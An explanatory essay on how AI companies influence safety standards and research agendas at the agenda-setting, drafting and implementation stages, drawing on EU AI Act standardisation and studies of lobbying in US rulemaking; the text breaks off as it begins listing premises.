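# When company input shapes AI safety standards and research agendas: agenda-setting, drafting or implementation

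## How AI safety standards and research agendas are made

AI safety standards set out how developers should test, document and control AI systems to keep them from seriously harming people. Research agendas are the questions that scientists choose to study, such as how to detect deception in a model or how to measure bias in hiring software. The two depend on each other, because a committee can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to run. Companies that build AI send engineers to the committees that write standards, and they supply money, computing power and model access for much of the research. Regulators, universities, consumer groups and trade unions also take part.

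A standard or research programme passes through three stages. In agenda-setting, before a draft exists, someone decides which problems to take up and how widely to define them. Drafting runs from the first text to the adopted one and includes comments and votes. Implementation covers everything after adoption, as companies and authorities interpret, apply, check and enforce the text. In practice the stages overlap. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission (the EU's executive) requested AI standards in May 2023 and revised the request in June 2025, when drafting was already well under way.

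### How a voluntary standard comes close to binding

A standard is a published document, usually written by a committee, that sets out agreed requirements or methods. Nobody has to follow it unless a law relies on it. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". For example, no inspector checks that printers take A4 paper, but a printer maker that ignored the A4 standard would sell few printers.

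Harmonised standards carry more weight. These are European standards that a recognised standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to such standards, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The EU AI Act of 2024 follows the same pattern. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks and allow for human oversight, but the Act does not specify exactly how.

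To turn a legal duty into a usable standard, the European Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. The request for the AI Act covers ten areas, from data quality and logging to cybersecurity. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national standards organisations run a public consultation on them. Once CEN and CENELEC have adopted a text, the Commission assesses it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, where EU laws appear.

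The standard creates a presumption of conformity only if it is cited. A company that follows the cited standard is then legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity.

A firm that sells software for screening job applicants can follow the cited standard and point to it if a regulator asks how the firm complies with the Act. It can also legally design its own procedures, which may be better, but it then has to show for itself that they comply, and the regulator may disagree. Many firms will prefer to follow the standard, so its wording will matter to them nearly as much as the wording of the Act.

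ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* limits the presumption to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Member states and the European Parliament can also object formally to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286 is the only AI standard so far to have completed the whole process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures by which a company governs, documents and checks its work over the life of an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17 of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14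 October, after the Commission cited it. During the three months in between, following the standard gave companies no presumption of conformity.

Citation also changes what the public may see. In a 2024 case, *Public.Resource.Org*, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as giving the public a right of access only after drafting is over. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect yet, so the ruling gives nobody a right to see them.

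The EU's reliance on these voluntary documents became clear when they were late. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The EU amended the Act to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, and the European Parliament briefing lists the missing standards among the reasons. General-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It pointed companies instead to a code of practice, which they may sign to show how they meet their duties, but signing does not give them a presumption of conformity.

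### Standards bodies, evaluation consortia and academic partnerships

Standards bodies have the most formal procedures. CEN and CENELEC work through national members, so an expert joins their AI committee, JTC 21, by applying to a national standards body. The committee includes businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs from more than 20 countries, according to its secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Commission officials attend and advise but do not draft or vote. Internationally, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI. JTC 21 identifies and adopts suitable texts from it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that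 cannot regulate AI companies, publishes voluntary guidance after workshops and rounds of public comment. Its best-known AI text is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023.

Because the international and European bodies are linked, companies can influence European standards indirectly through their work on ISO/IEC texts. However, Europe does not always adopt the international standard. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, for Article 17, but rejected it because it understood "risk" differently and its management system had a different overall objective. The Commission asked for a new European standard instead, which became EN 18286.

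An evaluation consortium is a group of companies, public bodies and researchers that jointly develops tests for AI systems. NIST convened one in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, universities and civil society groups. Members typically agree on which dangers to measure, write test tasks and scoring rules, and try them out on models. The result is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. A benchmark has no legal force of its own, but it can become part of a standard. The checklist that the Commission uses to assess harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively, and these tests must be developed before a standard can include them.

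In an academic partnership, a company gives a university or its researchers money, computing power, data, model access or joint posts. Choosing topics corresponds to agenda-setting, designing the study to drafting, and publishing and using the findings to implementation. A company can affect this research even if no clause restricts the researchers. For example, a team needs the developer's permission to examine the inner workings of a commercial model. It could study a freely downloadable model instead, but it would learn about a different system.

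| Setting | Agenda-setting | Drafting | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | A public authority requests standards, or members propose new work items; the scope follows from these decisions | Experts write the text in working groups; national bodies gather comments and vote (NIST drafts the text itself and invites comments) | Companies interpret and apply the text; authorities and auditors check; in the EU, the Commission first decides on citation |
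| Evaluation consortia | Members choose which risks and which kinds of system to test | Members write tasks and scoring rules and try them out on models | Developers run the tests and report scores; regulators, customers and standards writers decide what to make of them |
| Academic partnerships | Company and researchers choose topics, for instance through a call for proposals | Researchers design the study: the question, the data, the models and the measure of success | Researchers publish; companies, regulators and standards writers use the findings or leave them aside |

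Who has the right to decide varies from case to case. For harmonised standards, a public authority sets the formal agenda. Article 40 obliges the Commission to consult "relevant stakeholders" when it prepares a request, so companies can give their views but have no vote. They can also influence the agenda inside the standards bodies, where members can propose new work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees the whole programme, dealt with several such proposals for AI in September 2025 and acknowledged that some responded to market needs. In an academic partnership, the company may have full control of the agenda because it decides what to fund.

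### Why companies are involved at all

The basic case for involving companies is that they have relevant expertise and use the standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". It added that private firms are the main users of harmonised standards, so it seems reasonable for them to help develop the texts. The Commission was defending its own process against a complaint, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. A committee without engineers could easily demand a log that no system can produce, or a test that every system passes. Access is a further reason to involve companies in evaluation and research. Developers control their unreleased models and internal records, which outsiders can study only with the developer's cooperation or under legal compulsion.

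Under Article 40 of the AI Act, participants in the standards process must promote investment, innovation and competitiveness, and also ensure a balanced representation of interests. Participants include consumer representatives as well as companies. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, worked on the first AI Act standard from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

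Companies' expertise and practical experience are good reasons to listen to them, but weaker reasons to let them decide, especially when the choice is not technical. The committees also have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights, according to the background to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). For example, the maker of a hiring tool knows better than anyone how often the tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, but has no special authority to decide what error rate is acceptable.

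The opposing worry is that companies with a stake in lenient rules will shape standards and research to serve their own interests, in committees that do not make their membership or minutes public.

Neither the case for company involvement nor the worry about it settles which stage (agenda-setting, drafting or implementation) company input affects most. Reformers need to know this because their remedies apply to particular stages. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a replacement for Regulation 1025/2012 with new transparency and inclusivity requirements, which Adach (2026) welcomed on behalf of the open-source group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

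Open minutes and balanced committees are sensible remedies if companies have their largest effect during drafting. They would help little if the important decision came earlier, when the Commission settled the scope of its request or a funder picked its topics, because the minutes would then record a debate about details. The same is true if the decision comes later, when each company works out what an adopted clause requires of its product, because a balanced committee could adopt a strict text that has little effect.

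## What it means for company input to matter at a stage

Company input matters at a stage if the outcome would have been different without it. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence as political scientists usually do, as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. Testing for it requires comparing the real process with one that nobody can observe, in which the same people work on the same standard but companies stay out of that stage and can still lobby at the others. The outcome can be the wording of a standard or the conduct of the firms that follow it. Input that changes the wording but nobody's conduct matters only in the first sense.

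### Influence, participation and capture

Participation is much easier to observe than influence, since it only means being present, commenting or voting. For example, a company might send an engineer to every meeting on a standard for hiring software, and the engineer might file forty comments. If the committee rejects them all and the text would have been the same without the engineer, the company has participated but has not influenced the standard.

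An unchanged draft does not establish this, however. Perhaps a trade union wanted a stricter clause and the engineer's objections kept it out. Political scientists call this counteractive lobbying, and it can make an influential group look ineffective. Dür discusses a case study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. The EU set up no fund, yet the case study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had influenced only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. That seems right only if the EU would otherwise have set up the fund.

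A company can also get everything it asked for without having any influence. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man stops, but the sentry has exercised no power, because the man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one too. Similarly, a company's request that a committee limit the storage of logs to six months makes no difference if the committee has already chosen six months to protect applicants' privacy.

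The committee's reasons for agreeing still matter. If its members formed their view at a company workshop a year earlier, the company did have influence, but at an earlier stage. A study of the drafting alone would miss that influence and make the agreement look like a coincidence.

The third hard case is company input that improves the text. Suppose a draft requires hiring software to classify at least 90% of applicants correctly, and only 5% of applicants are suitable. A program that rejects everybody is right 95% of the time and passes. A company's engineer points this out, and the committee adds a limit on how many suitable applicants a program may reject. The company has clearly influenced the standard, and applicants are better off.

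Whether this is regulatory capture depends on the definition. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. The repaired accuracy test is not capture by this definition because it does not go against the public interest, even if the company also gains because a rival's product cannot pass. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broader definition, repeated in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process "through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which includes the engineer's help.

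The narrower definition is more useful here, but using it requires agreement on what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what AI regulation should aim for and collected 14 goals, from preventing harm to legal certainty. A strict rule also doesn't prove that companies lacked influence. In the classic account of capture, established firms want strict rules because such rules keep new competitors out, although most of the interviewees worried more about weak rules or none. People who disagree about whether an outcome is good can still agree on whether a company caused it, so it makes sense to settle the question of influence first.

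### Requirements that never reach a draft

In the cases so far, someone made a proposal. Bachrach and Baratz argued in 1962, and at more length a year later, that researchers who study only such proposals overlook a whole side of power. Their term "nondecision-making" means using a community's dominant values, institutions and procedures to limit decisions to "safe" issues.

Their example comes from a study of a small American town. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. A researcher who went through the town's votes would therefore find no trace of the conflict.

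The scope of an AI standard can have the same effect. If an authority asks only for rules on the technical quality of hiring software, a trade union that wants to restrict where employers may use the software has little reason to submit a proposal. The consultation record will then contain no proposal, reply or vote on such a restriction.

Anticipation leaves even less evidence of influence. Bachrach and Baratz use the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions", which describes how people trim their demands to what they expect others to accept. A president who sends Congress only bills that a majority will like may see them all become law. The president is following Congress, even though the result looks like presidential power. Dür's example is the European Commission, which is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform of agricultural policy.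 The lobbies can then have a large effect while doing very little.

People who write AI standards have a particular reason to anticipate how companies will react, because firms can decline to use a voluntary standard. A committee might leave out an independent audit because it expects the large developers to ignore any standard that includes one. The standard would have been stricter without those companies in the market, even though they may never have commented on it. Calling this "input" is a stretch. Dür uses the term "structural power" for the influence firms have simply because officials care where they invest. Rules on meetings and minutes would do little to limit this kind of influence.

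A critic can blame companies for any requirement missing from a standard, and the claim is hard to refute because a lack of evidence can seem to show only that the companies were discreet. Bachrach and Baratz expected the objection that nobody can observe a non-event. They conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but replied that researchers can observe the suppressed issue and the values and procedures that suppress it.

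Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argues that the concept of nondecisions confuses covert control with a general bias in the system, and that an ordinary study of decisions could provide everything it demands. The first objection applies to company influence. A committee may ignore the effect of hiring software on job quality because a company quietly persuaded the chair, or because engineers who write product standards rarely think about job quality. The standard would have been different without the company only in the first case.

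A claim that companies kept a requirement out of a standard can still be supported, but it needs evidence. There must be evidence that somebody wanted the requirement, such as a union's letter or a similar clause in another standard. There must also be evidence linking companies to its absence, such as a note of a meeting or a drafter's recollection. Finally, the obvious alternative explanations must be ruled out. If the minutes show that the committee dropped the requirement because nobody knew how to test for it, and no company had led the committee to believe that, the claim is probably wrong.

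### An invented example with ten requirements

Suppose a standard for hiring software could contain ten requirements, and companies oppose six of them. An authority first sets the scope and, after meeting companies in private, limits the standard to the product's technical features. This excludes three of the six requirements that companies oppose: an independent audit, public reporting of error rates, and a complaints procedure for rejected applicants.

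The first draft therefore has seven provisions. During drafting, companies persuade the committee to delete the requirement for human review of every rejection and to make the requirement to store logs for five years optional. The committee keeps the test for unequal error rates between men and women. The adopted standard has six provisions, one of them optional.

Companies got their way on five of the six requirements they opposed, including three before drafting began. Those three never appeared in a draft, so a researcher who compares the first draft with the adopted text will miss them. The researcher will find only that companies changed 2 of 7 provisions, which makes the committee look fairly independent.

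Counting the requirements that companies remove at each stage can overstate the effect of the earlier stage. Suppose companies get three requirements dropped during scoping (an audit, public reporting and a complaints procedure) and two more dropped during drafting. Scoping mattered more by three to two only if the first three requirements would have survived drafting. If companies would have defeated the audit and public reporting during drafting anyway, and failed only against the complaints procedure, then their staying out of scoping would have added just one requirement to the final standard, and scoping's own contribution is one requirement rather than three.

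| Stages at which companies have input | Opposed requirements removed or made optional |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Scoping only | 3 |
| Drafting only | 4 |
| Scoping and drafting | 5 |

The same table shows that if companies take part only in scoping, they win on three requirements instead of five, so their input during drafting accounts for two. Their input during scoping accounts for one, which makes three of the five requirements they changed. Companies could have defeated the other two, the audit and the public reporting, at either stage, so closing only one stage to companies will not restore either requirement.

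On the revised assumption, company input mattered more during drafting, even though more requirements disappeared during scoping. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether companies would have won later anyway. Researchers have had some success in measuring the effects of early lobbying on US regulations.

The count also gives every requirement equal weight. Dür points out that a lobbying group that succeeds on only 20% of issues may still be quite influential if those are the issues it cares about most. If the complaints procedure would have protected applicants better than human review and longer log storage combined, scoping harmed them more than drafting did. The example also leaves out what happens after the text is adopted. The surviving test for unequal error rates will achieve little if each firm may choose a convenient sample of applicants to run it on.

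### Which stages each method can see

Researchers cannot run the same committee with and without companies, so they rely on indirect methods. The simplest method measures participation by counting seats, meetings or lobbyists. Wei and colleagues report that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. That year, high-level members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with the AI industry.

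Such numbers can be only weakly linked to influence. Dür describes a US project on 98 policy issues in which a group's financial resources hardly predicted its success, and business groups did only slightly better than others. However, the researchers identified the issues by asking lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, so the project missed any issue that nobody had managed to raise.

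Another approach, which Dür calls measuring preference attainment, is to compare what each group asked for with the final text. This works for large numbers of issues, and it can pick up the results of secret lobbying because it relies only on the outcome. For the same reason, it has trouble distinguishing influence from mere agreement. It can also underestimate influence. One study of this type, on the 1992 climate convention, found that the United States had substantially less influence than the EU or Japan. Dür suggests this may be because the method gives low scores to actors with extreme positions, even if they pull the result a long way towards themselves.

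The choice of baseline matters too. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) compares measures with and without a "reversion point", the situation that would apply if no new decision were taken, and finds that they give different assessments of success. A company that wants no rule and gets a mild one has done well if the baseline is a strict proposal, but badly if the baseline is having no rule.

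Interviews and surveys can cover every stage, including private conversations that left no record, but they collect opinions. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists complain about each other's influence. Outside experts have no stake in this dispute, but they may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

Process tracing comes closest to testing for influence directly. The researcher follows the chain of events from a group's request, through its meetings and the officials' response, to the final text, and checks other explanations. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group. Cowles credited it with a causal role in the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty, because it had access to key decision-makers, its ideas reappeared in their decisions and the timing fitted.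 The method needs a lot of evidence on each case, and where documents are missing, researchers may wrongly conclude that there was no influence. They also tend to pick unusually controversial cases, which makes their findings hard to generalise.

| Method | What it records | Agenda-setting | Drafting | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting seats, meetings or lobbyists | Participation | Only contacts that someone registers | Committee members and commenters, if the lists are public | Little, because firms apply the text internally |
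| Matching comments to changes | Whether the text moved towards a request | Only if the authority published a draft scope for comment | Good coverage from the first public draft | Nothing after adoption |
| Interviews and surveys | Opinions about who had influence | Possible, if participants remember and will talk | Possible | Possible once firms use the text |
| Process tracing | The steps from a request to a result | Possible if early papers or witnesses are available | Usually the best documented | Possible if firms or authorities open their files |

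Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and recommends combining them. Comparing stages is also difficult because drafting produces the most written records, so a researcher who relies on published records will find most of the influence there, even if it was greater at another stage. This is a reason to look harder for evidence on the other stages, but it does not show that influence was greater at those stages.

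### Two studies of influence on AI policy

Two studies of AI policy show how easily a count of channels of influence can be mistaken for a measure of effect. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, including one group interview. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. After some open questions, they showed the interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked whether any were missing and which were most relevant to AI.

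| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about models | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status, meaning deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

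Wei and colleagues use "agenda-setting" for a type of influence that can occur at any stage, so the top row does not strongly support the view that the earliest stage matters most. Agenda-setting includes steering officials towards particular risks, promoting a company's own practices as the default standard, and choosing the metrics for safety or fairness, all of which a company can do in the middle of drafting. One interviewee did call the period before a legislative proposal exists "potentially the most important" because it fixes what the draft looks like. That is plausible, but it is one person's judgement, and the 15 interviews do not confirm it.

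The numbers also don't measure how much influence experts think each stage has. An expert who thinks agenda-setting decides everything and one who thinks it matters only a little each add one to the total. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They had less to say about enforcement, and Wei and colleagues suggest this is because no authority in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in early 2024. The interviews therefore cannot show that implementation matters less.

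*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and sponsored research to standard-setting by consortia that exclude other stakeholders. It reports 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common type was shaping public debate and knowledge, which often appeared alongside the narrative that regulation stifles innovation. The second most common was evading existing law or interpreting it in strained ways.

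Experts had collected the first 25 articles in a discussion forum, and 40% of them mentioned lobbying. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of major AI summits and the negotiations on the EU AI Act, and only 3% of them mentioned it. The difference presumably reflects how the articles were selected rather than how much companies lobbied. Lobbying takes place in private and seldom makes the news, and people who study capture save the stories that do appear.

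Two people coded each article independently, and at first they listed exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35, they had none in common. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any labels they couldn't agree on, so the final figures reflect more care than the initial results suggest, but another team might well have arrived at different ones.

Even a perfect count would not show the effect of company input, since an article can report a meeting with a minister that changed nothing. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not show causal effects on regulation. They can obscure this by classing an activity as a mechanism of capture before anyone has checked whether the resulting rule was worse for the public. The two studies are useful as lists of places to look for influence. Their findings on implementation also differ. Birhane and colleagues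 found many reports of companies disregarding or reinterpreting laws on privacy, copyright and competition, which were already in force and gave journalists violations to write about.

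## Early and late lobbying in US rulemaking

US federal agencies write binding rules through a fixed sequence of steps and publish dated documents along the way. Researchers can therefore compare what an agency first suggested with what it proposed and what it finally adopted, and can often find out who contacted it in between. The committees that write AI standards keep most of the equivalent documents private, so early and late influence on them is much harder to measure. Studies of US rulemaking cover subjects such as bridge inspections and factory emissions, but they are the best available evidence on whether lobbying works better before or after a draft exists.

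### The life of a US rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic procedure. During rule development, agency staff gather information, decide what to require and write a proposal. Some agencies start by publishing an advance notice, in which they describe a problem and ask the public questions about it. The agency then publishes the proposed rule and invites written comments, typically for two or three months. It revises the text and sends important rules to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which checks them against the president's priorities. OMB may already have reviewed the proposal. The agency then publishes the final rule, which has the force of law. Companies and campaign groups can still sue or ask the agency to reconsider, and the agency can amend the rule for years afterwards.

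In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Most of the time went into writing the proposal, which took the EPA a little under four years on average. Turning the proposal into a final rule took about another year and a half.

The law gives lobbyists a reason to start early. Agencies generally have to record private contacts with outsiders only after they have published a proposal. Courts can overturn a final rule that departs too far from the proposal, because the public had no fair chance to comment on the new parts. An agency that wants to avoid proposing the rule again will try to settle most of the content before it publishes the proposal, while it can still talk to people without recording it. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared public comment to Kabuki theatre,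 a stylised display of something that really happens elsewhere.

Rule development, however, includes both choosing the problem and its scope, which is agenda-setting, and writing the first full text, which is drafting. Most evidence of successful early lobbying covers a mixture of the two.

### Lobbying before the proposal

Naughton, Schmid and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, made the first attempt to measure the influence of early comments. They analysed almost 500 comments and 36 Department of Transportation rules that had begun with an advance notice, and interviewed agency officials. They found that early commenters strongly affected the agenda. Commenters influenced the content of future rules and helped to stop rules they did not want.

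Some early lobbying happens in private conversations rather than written comments. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied such conversations on 19 rules from seven transport-related agencies. These rules had also begun with an advance notice, so there was a list of people who had commented early. Yackee's team reached 133 of them by telephone and asked whether they had talked to officials outside the written process. Yackee also interviewed 15 officials for background.

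To measure success, the team recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less government involvement than the advance notice suggested. They then checked which way the agency had moved by the time it published a proposal or withdrew the rule. For 91 of the 133 commenters, the agency moved in the direction they wanted, toward less regulation in 68 cases and more in 23.

Of the 126 people who answered the question about private contacts, 49 had had at least one. Yackee estimated that a contact raised people's chance of getting the regulatory direction they wanted from 58% to 82%, controlling for whether Congress had required the advance notice and whether OMB had reviewed the proposal. The logistic regression coefficient is 1.22 (standard error 0.47), so a contact multiplies the odds of success by about 3.4. The estimates are fairly rough, with 90% confidence intervals of 46% to 71% without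 a contact and 72% to 90% with one.

Private contact seemed to help more in blocking rules than in shaping them. It raised the estimated chance of success by 41 percentage points for the seven rules that agencies withdrew, and by 18 points for the 12 that they finalised. Yackee sees some support for the idea of nondecisions, but calls the results only suggestive. There were only 41 observations for the withdrawn rules, and neither effect is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

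These results are weaker evidence about companies than one might expect, because early access seems to have helped whoever had it. Businesses accounted for only 31% of the people with private contacts. Government bodies, mostly state transport departments, accounted for 39%, and they rated the effect of their contacts higher, at an average of 2.8 out of 5 compared with 1.8 for businesses.

The 126 answers also rest on only 19 outcomes, because everyone who commented on a rule faced the same change in that rule. Yackee adjusted the standard errors for this, but 19 is still few. Officials may also have preferred to talk to people they already agreed with, in which case the conversations would correlate with success without causing it. Yackee's second measure, in which lobbyists rated their own influence, gave a similar result but is weaker evidence. Someone who got the desired rule may well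 credit a phone call, and the survey took place in 2006 and 2007, several years after some of the advance notices.

Advance notices are also unusual. Between spring 1995 and spring 2006, the government's register listed 647 rules that began with one, compared with 6,146 final rules in total. An agency may publish an advance notice because it has not made up its mind, and early comments would then have more effect than usual. Yackee points out that the bias could also run the other way, because officials who expect written answers have less need for private talks. We can't tell which effect is larger without a similar study of ordinary rules.

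Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese avoided this problem by counting regulatory proposals from 69 agencies between 2008 and 2014, whether or not they began with an advance notice. According to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in business lobbying of an agency was associated with a 25% drop in its proposals. They attribute this to agencies learning from heavy lobbying which businesses are able and willing to fight them in Congress or the courts.

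Of these studies, Acs and Coglianese's is the closest to agenda-setting in the strict sense, because they examined whether a proposal appears at all. In the transport studies, the agency had already chosen its topic and published questions about it. But Acs and Coglianese could not observe the rules that agencies decided not to propose. They controlled for the presidential administration and other factors, but something else may still have affected both lobbying and the number of proposals.

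### Who took part in the EPA's air-pollution rules

The EPA recorded many early contacts on its air-pollution rules even though it did not have to. Wagner and colleagues used these records to count who took part at each stage.

| Participation in 90 EPA rules | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
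| Share of all comments on the proposal | 81% | 4% |
| Rules challenged after adoption by this side alone | 9 | 4 |

The informal contacts include letters, calls and meetings. Industry also had an average of 86 exchanges per rule after formal EPA requests for information. State regulators had nine informal contacts per rule before the proposal. After adoption, industry and public interest groups both filed challenges to seven further rules.

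Much of the imbalance comes from the EPA's need for information. The law requires the agency to base emission limits on the best-performing plants in each industry, and companies know most about how their plants work. The EPA started more than a third of the informal written exchanges with industry.

Wagner and colleagues quote a company official whom Coglianese had interviewed earlier. The official's company spent about nine months writing its own version of a regulation and gave the EPA a 300-page document with technical data before the agency had really begun work. The official believed it had "a tremendous impact".

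The official may be right, but the early-stage contact counts cannot confirm it because they measure only participation. Wagner and colleagues had no EPA draft from before the contacts began, so they could not see what industry had changed.

Environmental groups also had an early role that the table doesn't show. The EPA wrote 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines. Wagner and colleagues expected that public interest groups had brought most or all of the lawsuits behind these deadlines, but had not yet confirmed this. If so, these groups strongly influenced when the EPA regulated, then mostly left the EPA and industry to discuss what the rules should require.

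### Lobbying after the proposal

Agencies can still change rules significantly after proposing them. For each air-pollution rule, the EPA made about 13 changes that it described as significant, in response to comments on about 22 issues. According to Wagner and colleagues, 83% of the changes weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes (correlation of 0.56).

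These counts are imprecise. The EPA usually did not name the commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. They could not separate large changes from small ones. The students who classified the changes often disagreed, and the reliability score for one category was 0.36, against a target of 0.75.

*When Will They Listen?* (Shapiro 2013) examined rules that attract more public attention. The study was published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a free-market think tank that relies on private donors, including foundations connected with the industrialist Charles Koch. Shapiro chose 12 rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million. He divided the agencies' published replies to comments into 708 issues and found that the agencies had made changes on 42% of them.

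| Type of comment | How often agencies agreed |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 54% |
| Request for less stringent regulation | 41% |
| Request for more stringent regulation | 35% |
| Comment on economic grounds | 29% |
| Comment on legal grounds | 14% |

Shapiro reports that agencies accepted 38% of the substantive requests overall. A think tank that generally favours lighter regulation has an interest in this subject, but the data come from the agencies' own published replies, which other researchers can check. A bigger problem is that the number of accepted comments may overstate commenters' influence. Shapiro suggests that an agency may propose more than it wants so that it has something to give away, or may concede points that are not central to the rule. Shapiro also left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because collecting the data would have taken too long.

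An older study by William West, which Shapiro summarises, gives some idea of how much agencies usually change rules. West looked at 42 rules and found significant changes in 16, but none that he considered fundamental.

Review by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives lobbyists another chance to influence a rule just before it becomes final. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, identified 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups lobbied OMB on only 126 of them. For 119 of these 126 rules, they used software to compare the text the agency sent to OMB with the text it published afterwards. On average the two versions differed by 18%, although half of the rules changed by 11% or less.

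Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change in the text. Each meeting that only industry groups attended was associated with an extra 2.3 points. The estimate for meetings with only public interest groups was higher, at 5 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Haeder and Yackee conclude that public interest groups do not appear to have the same influence. Their results support only a weaker claim, that the evidence is clear for industry groups and inconclusive for public interest groups.

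Some of the late changes had practical consequences. A Food and Drug Administration rule affected a common asthma drug, and a group lobbying OMB asked for a later effective date. The published rule allowed an extra year. In another case, the Social Security Administration wanted to take the scheduling of hearings away from its administrative law judges. The judges' union lobbied OMB, and the agency's mandatory programme became a three-year pilot.

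The software measured how much text had changed, but not whom the changes favoured. Lobbyists may also choose rules that OMB was likely to change anyway. Haeder and Yackee used a statistical correction for this selection, but they say the association may not be causal. However, they counted only changes during the last review, so their results omit any success the same lobbyists had with OMB at the proposal stage.

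Bargaining can continue after a rule is final. The EPA amended 63 of its 90 air-pollution rules, an average of five times each. Most of the amendments did not go through public comment. Wagner and colleagues could not establish how many resulted from lobbying, and some probably just corrected technical details. When disputes reached a court judgment, environmental groups successfully challenged five of the six rules.

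Late bargaining can also undo what a group won earlier. In a case Coglianese studied, 267 individuals and groups commented on a hazardous-waste rule for wood preserving, but only three groups took part in the litigation that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active during the rulemaking but stayed out of the litigation, which then undercut positions they had successfully argued for.

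### Does early input matter most?

The argument that it does needs four premises:

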